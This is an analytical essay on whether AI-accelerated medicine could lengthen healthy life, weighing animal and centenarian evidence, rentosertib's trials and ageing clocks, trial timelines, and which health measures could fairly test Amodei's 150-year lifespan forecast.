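Zhang and colleagues ran the same analysis on other animals. In two fly datasets, steeper curves tended to go with a smaller sick share of life, as Yang's theory predicts. In three mouse datasets, the sick share stayed the same or rose. Two of those datasets come from the studies Thapa and colleagues used, so they aren't independent evidence.

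Results from worms and flies may be a poor guide to effects in people. ScienceBlog (2025) reports that when Parish and colleagues analysed drugs tested in several species, the correlation between the drugs' effects on lifespan in simple animals and in mammals was only 0.28, which wasn't statistically significant.

### The same treatment can change the curve in different ways

Three studies of genetically varied female mice, which Mullis and colleagues compare, suggest that the same treatment doesn't always steepen the survival curve. If so, researchers can't use steepening to sort treatments into those that compress illness and those that don't. Eating less lengthened the mice's lives in all three studies. In one, cutting food by 30% reduced the time it took for the death rate to double from 193 days to 156, which makes the survival curve steeper. In a second, the same cut had no clear effect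 on the doubling time. In the third, the study of 937 mice, death rates rose more slowly when the mice ate less.

The results for rapamycin were just as inconsistent. Rapamycin had no significant effect on the doubling time in one study but raised it from 173 days to 323 in another.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reason is how much the untreated animals' ages at death varied. In their worms, and in the fly and mouse data that allowed a comparison, treatments tended to steepen the survival curve when those ages varied widely and to flatten it when they were similar. In rich countries, ages at death have already moved closer together, so if the same pattern holds in people, a treatment for ageing would be more likely to flatten the curve, with some people gaining many years and others few.

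Compression can also happen for unwelcome reasons. *Strong inhibition of insulin/IGF-1 signaling in early-mid adulthood compresses morbidity* describes a treatment that blocked a hormone pathway in adult worms. The worms stayed healthy for longer and their period of illness hardly changed, which is what doctors would hope for. But the treatment also made them age faster once they were old, which may be partly why their period of illness didn't grow. According to the paper, a similar treatment in humans would achieve compression partly by speeding up ageing in frail old people. That outcome would still fulfil a forecast that promised only a smaller share of life in illness.

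### People who live past 100

No treatment has yet slowed ageing in humans, so the human evidence comes from people who seem to age slowly without treatment. Most people who reach 100 have had a major disease by then, though disability usually comes late. *The Genetics of Extreme Longevity* reports that when researchers in the New England study began recruiting people aged 105 and over, they found that diseases had started much later in this group.

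A larger comparison, published by Andersen and colleagues in 2012, found a similar pattern. *Why Some People Live Past 100* lists its participants as including 884 people aged 100 to 104, 430 aged 105 to 109, 104 aged 110 to 119, 343 in their nineties, and 436 controls. The older the group, the later disease and disability had begun. In those who lived beyond about 107, both came very late in life.

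This supports Fries less strongly than it first appears to, because Andersen and colleagues grouped people by how long they had lived, which makes a late start to illness almost inevitable. A woman who develops heart failure at 70 has very little chance of reaching 110. Most people who do reach it avoided fatal diseases for a century, whether they aged slowly or were lucky. The comparison shows what very long lives have been like, but not whether a treatment that lengthened ordinary lives would make them similar.

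The researchers followed people for an average of only three years, so they must have relied on records and memories for most of each person's medical history. A relative asked about a 108-year-old may not know about an illness from the 1970s, and leaving it out would make disease appear to start later than it did.

Selection is even more obvious in the Super-Seniors Study. Its researchers were looking for genes that protect health, so they chose people aged 85 or over who had never been diagnosed with cancer, cardiovascular disease, diabetes, dementia or major lung disease. *10-year follow-up of the Super-Seniors Study* notes that research on people in their fifties and early sixties found no compression, so compression may occur only among those who live longest.

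People with an inherited lack of growth hormone in Itabaianinha, in the Brazilian state of Sergipe, provide a better comparison, because researchers didn't select them for long life or good health. *The state of Sergipe contribution to GH research* reports that they stay active and generally healthy into old age, but live only about as long as relatives without the condition. Mice with similar mutations live much longer than normal mice. If the Brazilian findings are right, a change that slows ageing in mice can give people more healthy years without giving them longer lives. That would be the compression Fries hoped for, but it wouldn't help people live to 150. However, these people have lacked the hormone since birth, and a drug started at 60 might work quite differently.

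## How soon AI-discovered treatments can show health gains

A new treatment has to get through four steps before it can change the health of a population. Researchers find a candidate, they test it in people, doctors and patients start using it, and the effect becomes large enough to appear in national health figures. There is fairly good evidence that AI shortens the first step, but much less that it shortens the other three, which take up most of the time.

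### Finding a candidate

The best-documented case is rentosertib, a drug made by Alex Zhavoronkov's company, Insilico, to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). IPF is a disease of unknown cause that gradually scars the lungs, mostly in older people. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. Existing drugs slow the loss of lung function but don't reverse it.

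Insilico used one AI program to find a protein to target and another to generate molecules that might block it. The first program used data from scarred tissue, along with research papers and patents, and also scored proteins for their relevance to ageing. Its top candidate among enzymes of one type was TNIK, which few people had considered as a target for this disease. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the second program's molecules had to form hydrogen bonds with one part of TNIK and fill a deep pocket in the protein.

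*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a molecule ready for safety testing took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review article, puts the industry's usual time at three to five years. By those figures, AI saved 1.5 to 3.5 years.

One successful drug isn't a controlled comparison, and companies are more likely to publicise their fastest projects. But Albert Bourla, the chief executive of Pfizer, described a similar change on a panel with Amodei, saying that AI is cutting drug discovery from years to months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

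Most drug candidates fail later in development. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026) puts the failure rate at about 90% and the cost of taking a drug through every stage of trials at more than $1 billion. AI could matter more by raising the share of drugs that succeed than by saving two years at the start.

We can't yet tell whether AI makes drugs more likely to succeed in trials. Trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety, usually in healthy volunteers, phase 2 looks for the right dose and early signs of benefit, and phase 3 tests whether the drug works in a larger group of patients. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes rentosertib's phase 3 trial as the world's first for a drug made with generative AI. If that is right, such drugs have no phase 3 success rate yet. Good phase 1 results wouldn't tell us much either, because a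 drug can pass phase 1 by being safe even if it doesn't work. A Bloomberg Law headline from May 2026 suggests that the first US approval of an AI-designed drug was still to come.

### Rentosertib in patients

Rentosertib passed a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people. Then, in a phase 2a trial, researchers at 21 sites in China randomly divided 71 patients into four groups. Three groups took the drug for 12 weeks (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day), and the fourth took a placebo. Patients could stay on their usual medicines.

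The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group on 60 mg and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. The smallest change that matters to patients is thought to be about 80 millilitres, so the gain is large enough if later trials confirm it.

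There are several reasons to wait for the larger trial. Each group had only about 18 patients. Seven people stopped taking the drug because of liver toxicity, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, a standard treatment. Patients' coughing improved at the highest dose, but AJMC reports that the overall quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive". Promising drugs for IPF have also failed in late trials several times in the past decade, according to Springer Nature Research Communities' *AI Meets IPF*.

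A gain of this size is not unique to AI-designed drugs. HCPLive (2026) reports that tazarotene, a compound doctors have long used on the skin, improved lung capacity by 99 millilitres over placebo in a phase 2a trial. The equivalent figure for rentosertib is about 119 millilitres.

Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient in phase 3 had received a dose. The trial should enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks. If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish in the autumn of 2028.

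### Six ageing clocks

*Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (Zhavoronkov, 2026) looked for signs that rentosertib also acts on ageing, using blood samples from 42 of the 71 patients. Ageing clocks are statistical models that estimate biological age from molecular or clinical data, and the six in this study all use blood proteins. Some were trained to predict chronological age and others to predict death.

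All six clocks estimated younger ages for patients on the drug than for those on placebo. The effect was largest after four weeks in the group taking 30 mg twice a day, whose ages were 2.7 to 3.5 years lower than the researchers expected on the clocks trained on age. Zhavoronkov told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest reduction on any clock was six years.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Of the researchers' 54 comparisons between clocks, doses and dates, 21 were statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the patients' labels, they got fewer than one significant result on average.

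A better explanation may be that the drug was treating the patients' lungs. IPF causes inflammation and changes many proteins in the blood, and some of the same proteins change with age. A drug that made the lungs healthier would therefore lower a clock's estimate of a patient's age even if it had no effect on ageing. One of the journal's reviewers called this the central problem with the study and wrote that the findings were "entirely consistent with pure disease modification".

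The researchers had replied that changes in lung capacity and in biological age were only weakly related. But lung capacity is just one aspect of the disease, and a patient's inflammation could improve while their lung capacity stays the same. Another reviewer thought the researchers had adequately answered most of the earlier criticisms.

Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, found the agreement between the clocks more convincing than the size of the effect, saying that they share neither inputs nor training data. One reviewer disagreed, saying that the clocks share many proteins and were trained on similar outcomes. Even if Levitt is right and the six clocks are independent, they would still agree if they were all detecting the effect of treating a lung disease.

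The timing is also odd, because the effect was largest at week 4 and had partly faded by week 12, although patients were still taking the drug. The group whose lungs improved most, on 60 mg once a day, had less consistent clock results than the group on 30 mg twice a day. Zhavoronkov and his co-authors found that only 5–9% of the changes in individual proteins were temporary, so they suggest that the clocks may have missed lasting changes. Either the clocks are unreliable for following a treatment, or some of the benefit disappeared within three months.

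All 42 patients had completed the trial, so the analysis also leaves out people who quit because of side effects. In response to the reviewers, the team removed or toned down its claims about rejuvenation and presented the study as a "blueprint" for using clocks in trials of other drugs.

A lasting reduction of three years in true biological age would add around three years of life, but a 12-week trial can't show such an effect. Zhavoronkov acknowledged this to Negrin Ochoa, estimating that it would take a decade to prove that rentosertib works against ageing, "if it gets approved".

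### What would make a clock good enough

Aging clocks matter to forecasts of longer life because researchers could use them to test treatments without waiting for people to fall ill or die. A measurement that replaces the outcome that matters to patients is called a surrogate endpoint.

To validate a surrogate, researchers must show that when a treatment changes it, the treatment also changes the outcome by a predictable amount. Showing that the surrogate predicts the outcome isn't enough. Grey hair predicts death fairly well, because older people have more of it, but dyeing it doesn't help anyone live longer. Researchers therefore need trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, preferably for several different treatments.

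Ageing clocks have passed only the first part of this test. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* (2025) describes clocks trained on blood proteins from 43,616 people in the UK and checked on people in China and the United States. People whose organs looked old for their age were more likely to fall ill or die, even after the researchers allowed for known clinical and genetic risks. The clocks can therefore help find people at high risk, but the study does not show whether a drug that lowers a clock's reading also lowers the risk.

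Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* warns that any ageing clock could overestimate or underestimate a treatment's effect, because researchers haven't worked out how the molecules it measures relate to the causes of ageing. No medicines regulator approves drugs based on a change in protein age.

One reviewer argued that a clock doesn't need to measure a cause of ageing to be useful, as long as it reliably predicts outcomes that matter. That seems right, since doctors use many markers without knowing exactly how they relate to a disease. But researchers still need evidence that the predictions hold under treatment, and the first trials to collect it will be as slow as the ones that clocks are meant to replace. Researchers could save some time by testing stored blood from finished trials in which they already know who died, though this would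 work less well for a new kind of treatment than for drugs similar to those in the old trials.

Amodei specifies that the biomarkers of ageing he hopes for should be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. An ageing clock might work well as long as nobody designs drugs to lower its reading. If millions of copies of an AI searched for molecules that lowered it, some of those molecules would succeed by changing the proteins the clock measures without making anyone healthier.

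Rentosertib is a mild example. Insilico chose TNIK as the drug's target partly because of its connection with ageing, then used ageing clocks to judge the drug's effects. The drug affected many proteins that the clocks use, and the research team at first counted this as evidence. A reviewer called this reasoning circular, and the team agreed and removed the analysis.

### Could a trial take only a year?

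Amodei argues that trials are slow because most drugs barely work. Researchers need enormous studies to distinguish a small benefit from none, and regulators must weigh that benefit against the side effects. Drugs that work very well go through faster. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators authorised in nine months, though he thinks it should have taken about two. He expects around one year per drug to be feasible, with many drugs in trials at once.

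Amodei is right that strong effects allow smaller trials. If a drug's effect doubles, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect it. But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. The phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, another new IPF drug, had 1,177 patients, as AJMC (2025) reports. Rentosertib's will have about a quarter of that number but last the same 52 weeks, since researchers need time to see whether patients' lungs are still deteriorating.

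The COVID vaccine trials were unusually quick, even though they enrolled tens of thousands of people, because the virus was spreading so fast that many unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months. Moderna's cancer vaccine uses similar technology, but its trials have to show that it prevents tumours from coming back, which can take years. It entered trials in September 2022, according to Transformer, and its results were making headlines in August 2026, almost four years later.

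Some delays have nothing to do with how well a drug works. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies to Amodei that a trial may have to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, satisfy unclear regulations and ship vials that must stay cold. AI could help with some of this. Fortune (2026) estimates that a drug spends about seven years in clinical trials, two of them on paperwork, so eliminating the paperwork would still leave about five years.

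Amodei also hopes that better laboratory models or simulations will reduce the number of attempts needed in people. The US Food and Drug Administration has begun to issue guidance on using AI in decisions about drugs. But the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that predicting that a drug will help patients isn't evidence that it does, and recommends testing whether each model is credible for the particular decision it supports. A simulation of human ageing would be especially hard to test, because researchers would have to compare its predictions with decades of real ageing.

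Drugs that slow ageing are the hardest to test quickly. They don't make anyone younger, so treated people at first have the same risk of dying as untreated people. The difference in risk then grows as the untreated people age. The table shows what would happen if a drug stopped ageing completely in 70-year-old women. Their death rate is about 2.1% a year, estimated by working back from the Belgian figure for 80-year-olds. The last column gives the number of women a trial would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

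| Length of trial | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Reduction in deaths | Women needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2% | 2.1% | 4% | About 800,000 |
| 4 years | 9.5% | 8.0% | 16% | About 11,000 |
| 10 years | 28% | 19% | 33% | About 600 |

Even the most powerful drug of this kind would have an almost undetectable effect after a year. Amodei's argument is much stronger for rejuvenation. If a treatment gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 50-year-olds, their deaths would immediately fall by more than 80%, and a one-year trial with about 1,250 people would probably be enough to detect the effect.

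Researchers can also count something more common than death, such as new disabilities or new cases of any major disease. If the outcome were four times as common and the drug reduced it by the same proportion, the four-year trial would need about 3,000 people instead of 11,000, though it would take just as long. It would also measure something closer to healthy life.

### Trials aimed at ageing

Researchers have proposed a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, that would count several age-related diseases together as one outcome. Most trials so far have been tiny. Zhavoronkov and his co-authors cite a review of 22 human trials of rapamycin, a drug with some of the best results in mice. Half had 38 participants or fewer, ten had fewer than 20, and half lasted 82 days or less.

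Trials of this size can find common side effects and changes in the blood, but they have almost no chance of detecting a difference in disability or death. Even in a year-long trial of 38 people in their seventies, about one participant would be expected to die.

A more recent British trial has a similar limitation. Healthy older volunteers take metformin, fisetin or spermidine for three weeks, and researchers then check samples of their fat for senescent cells, according to the ISRCTN trial registry. The trial has no placebo group. A fall in senescent cells would give the researchers reason to run a longer trial, but it wouldn't show whether the volunteers will stay healthy for longer.

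Short trials depend on aging clocks that nobody has validated, and the long trials that could validate them are expensive. AI doesn't solve this problem, but a company that made a lot of money from AI could pay for the long trials and start them now.

### From discovery to national figures

Approval doesn't guarantee that patients will take a drug. Only about 25% of Americans with IPF had received one of the approved treatments, according to a company figure in Respiratory Therapy, even though the disease is usually fatal. The company attributes this to the drugs' modest benefits and unpleasant side effects. Price could also slow the uptake of newer drugs. Drug Discovery News reports that the older IPF drugs are about to lose their patents and become cheaper, which will make them hard to replace.

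Amodei could reply that people would be keener to take a drug that worked very well. That is probably true, but a drug against ageing would be for people who feel healthy, and they may be less willing to accept side effects than people with a fatal disease.

We can make a rough estimate of the time from the start of a project to a visible rise in disability-free life expectancy at 65. The calculation follows one successful drug meant for most older people and makes these assumptions:

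1. Finding the drug takes four years at the usual pace and 18 months with AI.
2. Trials take seven years at the usual pace and one year at Amodei's.
3. Use of the drug among people over 65 grows by 2.5 percentage points a year, about as fast as statins spread among older Americans without heart disease. In the fastest scenario, it grows by 10 points a year.
4. Each user eventually gains four years without disability. Half of that gain appears in surveys within five years of starting the drug, because most people who are already disabled remain so.
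5. National surveys can detect a rise of half a year, and collecting and publishing the results takes two years.

| Years needed for each step | Usual pace | Faster discovery | Faster discovery and trials | Faster uptake as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the drug | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Testing it in people | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Use spreads until the gain reaches half a year | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 5 |
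| Collecting and publishing survey results | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 23.5 | 21 | 15 | 9.5 |

For a project that began at the start of 2027, the rise would become visible in mid-2050 at the usual pace and in 2048 with faster discovery. Amodei's one-year trials would bring it forward to 2042, and faster uptake would bring it forward to mid-2036. Faster discovery, the only one of these improvements that AI has demonstrated so far, saves two and a half years out of more than twenty.

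These totals are probably too short because they leave out safety tests in animals and the time regulators take to review the results. The assumed gain of four years per user is also generous. Chernew and colleagues attributed a gain of about three months across the older population to all the advances in heart treatment between 1992 and 2008. If each user gained two years instead of four, use would have to spread at the same pace as statins for about 16 years before surveys showed a rise of half a year.

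But AI could produce many drugs at once, and ten drugs that each gave users a few extra months could together reach the half-year threshold sooner than any one of them alone. A treatment that reversed existing disability would also show up sooner than one that only prevented it, since surveys would record the improvement as soon as patients recovered. Rentosertib will probably never visibly change these figures, however well it works, because too few people have IPF.

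## The measures by which AI health forecasts should be judged

To test a forecast fairly, we have to choose the measures before anyone knows the results. Amodei forecasts a lifespan of 150 years, but he gives no fixed start date, doesn't say whose lives he means and offers no figure for health. Whatever happens by 2036, he and his critics could each pick a statistic that supports them. Between 1991 and 2011, for example, older women in England gained 4.4 years without cognitive impairment but only half a year without disability.

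### What a good test needs

A good measure for this purpose would meet five conditions:

1. It counts something that matters to people, such as being alive or being able to wash and dress.
2. Researchers can compare it over time, because they ask the same questions of the same kinds of people.
3. It changes within the forecast period, which for Amodei is 5 to 10 years.
4. It is hard to improve the figure without improving anyone's health.
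5. We can tell from it whether people are living longer, living in better health, or both.

No measure in common use meets all five. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections and the problems described after the table.

| Measure | Matters to people | Comparable over time | Responds in 10 years | Hard to game | Separates longer from better life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
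| Life expectancy at birth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Life expectancy at 65 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum lifespan | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| HALE | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | With life expectancy |
| Years without any disability | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | With life expectancy |
| Years without severe disability | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | With life expectancy |
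| Self-rated healthy years | Yes | No | Yes | No | With life expectancy |
| Disease-free years | Partly | No | Partly | No | With life expectancy |
| Frailty index or intrinsic capacity | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Ageing clocks | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Life expectancy fails only the last condition, but that failure is serious because life expectancy can rise while the number of years people live in good health falls. *The Value of Healthy Longevity and Increasing Returns to Tackling Ageing* (Ashwin, Ellison and Scott, 2025) cites World Health Organization estimates that life expectancy in the United States rose by 2.5 years between 2000 and 2023, while healthy life expectancy fell by 1.4 years.

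Life expectancy at 65 is a better measure than life expectancy at birth for judging claims about ageing, because deaths among the young don't affect it. Ashwin, Ellison and Scott estimate that between 2019 and 2023, conditions that do most of their harm in early adulthood reduced American life expectancy at birth by 0.32 years, but reduced remaining life expectancy at 60 by only 0.03 years.

Maximum lifespan changes far too slowly to be used to judge AI health forecasts. Nobody has verifiably lived past 122, so an 80-year-old who received a perfect treatment in 2030 couldn't break the record until 2072.

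HALE and the other healthy life expectancies can rise just because people live longer, so forecasts should also be judged by the morbidity gap. Healthy life expectancies also depend heavily on method. The OECD's *Living longer, living healthier?* (2024) compares HALE with Eurostat's measure of years without activity limitations. Every EU country except Sweden ranks differently on the two measures, and the average shift is six places.

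Severe disability is a better target than disability of any severity. A person who can't get dressed alone is likely to give the same survey answer in 2026 and 2036, while someone who finds heavy shopping a bit harder might not. Severe disability also accounts for more of the need for care. But researchers who tracked only severe disability would have missed most of the increase among English women, so they should publish both figures.

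Measures of self-rated health depend on people's expectations and on how their answers are scored. The OECD explains that Eurostat counts people who call their health "fair" as healthy. Britain's Office for National Statistics doesn't, so the same answers would give a much higher figure for good health under Eurostat's scoring.

AI could reduce recorded disease-free years just by finding more disease. If software that reads scans finds mild heart disease in millions of people who feel well, their recorded disease-free life ends on the day of diagnosis, even if early treatment saves their lives.

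A frailty index describes health at a given age, so it doesn't improve just because people live longer. The same is true of intrinsic capacity, the World Health Organization's term for a person's combined physical and mental abilities. Such scores are hard to convert into years because any cut-off for frailty is arbitrary. Dudley Lamming's "frailty-adjusted mouse years" avoid a cut-off by marking down each year according to the animal's frailty, much as HALE does for people. But Thapa and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes animals start with no frailty, though many experiments begin in middle age.

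Ageing clocks respond fastest, but nobody has shown that lowering a clock's reading makes people healthier. The review *Beyond the hallmarks of aging* describes both clocks and frailty indices as largely correlational. It also argues that a few fatal conditions often determine how long animals and people live, so a treatment can lengthen life by delaying those conditions without slowing ageing in general. A rise in life expectancy would therefore not prove that AI had slowed ageing.

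Thapa and colleagues also describe the mistake of concluding that two gains differ because only one is statistically significant. A study might find a significant gain in length of life and a nonsignificant gain in health only because its health measure is noisier. Researchers need to estimate the change in years of illness directly, with its own margin of error.

The best choice is therefore to use death rates and severe disability together, both measured at the same fixed ages. HALE is a useful check because it includes conditions such as depression and hearing loss, which a list of everyday tasks mostly misses.

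### The EU's target for 2020

The European Union aimed for an average of two more healthy life years at birth by 2020, using Eurostat's measure of years without activity limitations. Lagiewka (2012), who worked in the European Commission's health department, sets out the calculations behind the target in *European innovation partnership on active and healthy ageing*.

Lagiewka took 2008 as the starting point, when men could expect to live 74.9 years, 60.6 of them healthy, and women 81.4 years, 61.8 of them healthy. Official projections showed life expectancy rising by 2.1 years for men and 1.6 for women by 2020. Since nobody could predict how healthy those added years would be, Lagiewka worked out three scenarios, named after the predictions of Fries, Manton and Gruenberg.

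| Scenario | Assumption | Healthy years gained, men | Healthy years gained, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | All added years are healthy | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Dynamic equilibrium | The healthy share of life stays the same | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Expansion | No added years are healthy | 0 | 0 |

(The gains in the first row should equal the gains in life expectancy. Lagiewka doesn't explain why they are slightly smaller.)

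The two-year target matched the best scenario for men and exceeded the best one for women by 0.6 years, so it was very ambitious, although Lagiewka thought it achievable. Even the compression scenario was less optimistic than Fries, who expected the number of years with limitations to fall, whereas the scenario kept it about the same. The middle scenario left out Manton's main idea, that illness would become milder, because Eurostat's measure counts mild and severe limitations alike.

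*EU and UK targets for healthy life expectancy*, a 2021 review, concluded that the EU was likely to reach the target. More recent figures seem to support this for men. Eurostat's *Healthy life years statistics* (2025) gives 62.8 healthy years for men and 63.3 for women in 2023, 2.2 and 1.5 more than in Lagiewka's baseline. Life expectancy rose by more than this, 3.8 years for men and 2.6 for women, so years with limitations also rose, by 1.6 for men and 1.1 for women.

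But these figures aren't really comparable. Britain has left the EU and Croatia has joined, and Lagiewka calculated the 2008 averages from national figures because Eurostat's data had gaps. The larger problem is that most member states changed their survey at some point. In 2015, Germany added an opening question that made people with mild limitations choose between "yes" and "no". According to the OECD, German healthy life expectancy immediately rose by ten years. When Germany dropped the question in 2022, healthy life expectancy fell by 4.5 years.

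Germany has a little under a fifth of the EU's population, so a ten-year rise there would add roughly 1.8 years to an average weighted by population. A change to Germany's questionnaire alone could therefore have produced nearly all of the two-year gain by 2020. The effect would be only about 0.4 years if every country counted equally, but other countries changed their surveys too, so we can't tell whether the EU met its target.

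National differences also cast doubt on the measure. In Eurostat's 2023 figures, men in Bulgaria live 92.0% of their lives without limitations and men in Denmark 71.4%. Bulgarian women have the shortest life expectancy of any women in the EU but the largest share of healthy years. People in the two countries probably understand the survey question differently. Eurostat also leaves out people in care homes.

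A target for a single year can also be missed for reasons unrelated to whether the policy worked. COVID-19, for example, reduced life expectancy in the EU by more than a year between 2019 and 2021. A three-year average would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

Even perfect data wouldn't have shown whether the EU's programme caused any improvement. To estimate the projects' effect, the EU's Joint Research Centre had to adapt the healthy life years method and build a separate model. It will be similarly difficult to tell whether AI has improved health. If Americans are healthier in 2036, AI companies may claim credit for an improvement that came from less smoking or from drugs that already existed.

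In 2018 Britain's government set a vaguer target, "at least 5 extra healthy, independent years of life by 2035", and promised to narrow the gap between rich and poor. The wording doesn't identify a measure, and the choice of measure could decide whether the target is met. If the trends of 1991 to 2011 continued, older women in England would gain nearly four years without cognitive impairment between 2018 and 2035, but less than half a year without disability.

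### Poor health in a life of 150 years

If life expectancy reached 150, a small change in the share of life spent ill would add or remove many years of illness. On Hay and colleagues' figures, people would spend about 22 years in poor health at today's share, and about 27 if the added years were only as healthy as those gained since 1990. To keep the total at today's 10.7 years, people would have to spend only 7.1% of their lives in poor health (10.7/150), about half of today's share.

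| Assumption | Years in good health | Years in poor health | Share in poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| World in 2023 | 63.1 | 10.7 | 14.5% |
| 150 years, 78% of added years healthy | 123 | 27 | 18% |
| 150 years, same share as now | 128 | 22 | 14.5% |
| 150 years, all added years healthy | 139 | 10.7 | 7.1% |

These years of lost health are weighted by severity, as in HALE, so people would actually be ill for much longer. At an average severity of 0.3, a loss of 22 years would mean about 73 calendar years of illness.

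Women aged 65 in England in 2011 could expect to spend 3.5 years with moderate or severe disability, about 17% of their remaining lives. At the same share, someone who lived to 150 would spend more than 14 of the 85 years after 65 with that level of disability. To keep the figure at 3.5 years, the share would have to fall to about 4%.

Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, estimated what would happen if the diseases of old age disappeared. They used an algorithm to sort 304 diseases and injuries into four groups by the ages at which they do most harm. The group they call ageing-related contains those whose harm keeps rising with age, including most heart disease, type 2 diabetes, dementia and some cancers.

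Eliminating that whole group would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy and 20.4 years to healthy life expectancy. Years in poor health would fall by three, which is the kind of change Fries predicted, absolute compression. People would still spend about 8.6% of their lives in poor health. If they lived to 150 and that share stayed the same, they would spend about 13 years in poor health, more than they do now.

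Life expectancy would be only a little over 90, however, because old people would still die of causes the algorithm puts in other groups, such as intestinal infections. Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues conclude that ending ageing-related diseases can't produce extreme average lifespans. This seriously undermines the expectation that a list of cures will take us to 150. It applies less to a treatment that slows ageing itself, because the calculation holds death rates from those other causes fixed, whereas a body that stayed younger would presumably also survive infections better.

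They also write that tackling ageing-related diseases is the only way to compress morbidity. They seem to mean illness at the end of life, because their figures suggest other ways to reduce the total years spent in poor health. Ending the diseases that peak in later adulthood, which include mental disorders, would add only 1.2 years of life but would cut years in poor health from about 10.8 to about 8.2, nearly as much as ending ageing-related diseases would.

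### Whether a longer life with more illness is still better

Most people would surely prefer 123 healthy years and 27 unhealthy ones to the 63 healthy and 11 unhealthy years they can expect now. If so, it seems odd to count a wider morbidity gap against a forecast.

In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) estimated how much Americans would be willing to pay for longer life, better health or both. They started from the value of a statistical life, which US government agencies use to decide which safety measures are worth their cost, and set it at $11.5 million for an average adult. In their model, people get value from each future year through spending and leisure, and enjoy both more when they are healthy. A year counts for less the further away it is and the less likely the person is to live to see it.

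"The Economic Value of Targeting Aging" compares several cases named after fictional characters. Swift's Struldbruggs live longer while their health declines at the usual pace. Dorian Gray stays healthier but dies at the usual age. Peter Pan ages more slowly, so he lives longer and in better health. The table shows what each additional year would be worth to a 40-year-old.

| Case | What the person gains | First year | Tenth year | Thirtieth year |
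|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struldbrugg | A year of life, with health declining as now | $199,400 | $149,100 | $74,300 |
| Peter Pan | A year of life through slower ageing | $333,900 | $286,300 | $189,600 |
| Dorian Gray | A healthy year, with no change in length of life | $429,700 | $331,600 | Not possible |

The top row supports the objection, since even the thirtieth extra year has a positive value despite worsening health. But the model almost guarantees this result. Poor health can reduce the value of a year but can't make it negative, so no illness in the model is worse than death. Ashwin, Ellison and Scott also point out that in this kind of model, illness makes people enjoy both an extra year and their money less, so it doesn't directly reduce the amount they would pay for the year. The dollar figures are therefore weak evidence about how much people value years of illness.

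The Struldbrugg case also assumes that people's health at each age stays the same, so the added illness comes only in added years. If people become less healthy at ages they would have reached anyway, they can lose more than they gain. Ashwin, Ellison and Scott estimate that this happened in the United States between 2010 and 2019. Life expectancy rose slightly, but changes in health and survival together cost the average American about $7,100 a year. (If better diagnosis explains part of the recorded increase in illness, the true loss was smaller.)

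The comparison between rows is more informative than the dollar amounts. To a 40-year-old, a first extra healthy year is worth about twice as much as a first extra year of life with health declining as it does now. This gives AI companies a reason to care about back pain and depression as well as cancer. But the model leaves out how hard each kind of gain would be to achieve, so it can't determine where they should spend their money.

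A treatment can be very valuable and still widen the morbidity gap. Scott and colleagues modelled the diabetes drug metformin, using a study of 41,204 older men with diabetes. If people took it from the age of 75 and it worked as well for everyone, life expectancy at birth would rise by 2.9 years and healthy life expectancy by at most 2.5. The total benefit would often match or exceed that of eliminating cancer. Large trials haven't confirmed that metformin has these effects.

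Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues add that progress against ageing-related disease becomes more valuable the further it goes. In their model, eliminating these diseases would by 2100 do 10.7 times as much good as cutting them by a quarter. If the benefit grew in proportion to the reduction in disease, it would be only four times as much. It grows faster because people saved from one disease live on to benefit from progress against the others. But the model measures good by adding up healthy years across everyone alive. The extra benefit comes from having more old people alive, while the gain from better health at each age grows only in proportion to the reduction in disease. The total is therefore a poor test of whether individuals are healthier.

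The objection is correct that a wider morbidity gap doesn't make longer life a bad thing, but forecasters who expect more years of illness should still say how many. A government that plans for 11 years of poor health per person will have far too few carers if the actual figure is 27.

### A testable version of Amodei's forecast

A testable health forecast needs a start date and deadline, a population, measures of survival and health, a threshold for each measure, and early signs of whether it is on course. These are hard to specify for Amodei's forecast because statisticians can't observe a life expectancy of 150. They would need death rates at ages 130 and 140, and nobody is that old. Death rates between ages 65 and 84 are a practical substitute. Under the eight-year rule, those rates would have to fall to about 1/430 of their present level for life expectancy to reach 150.

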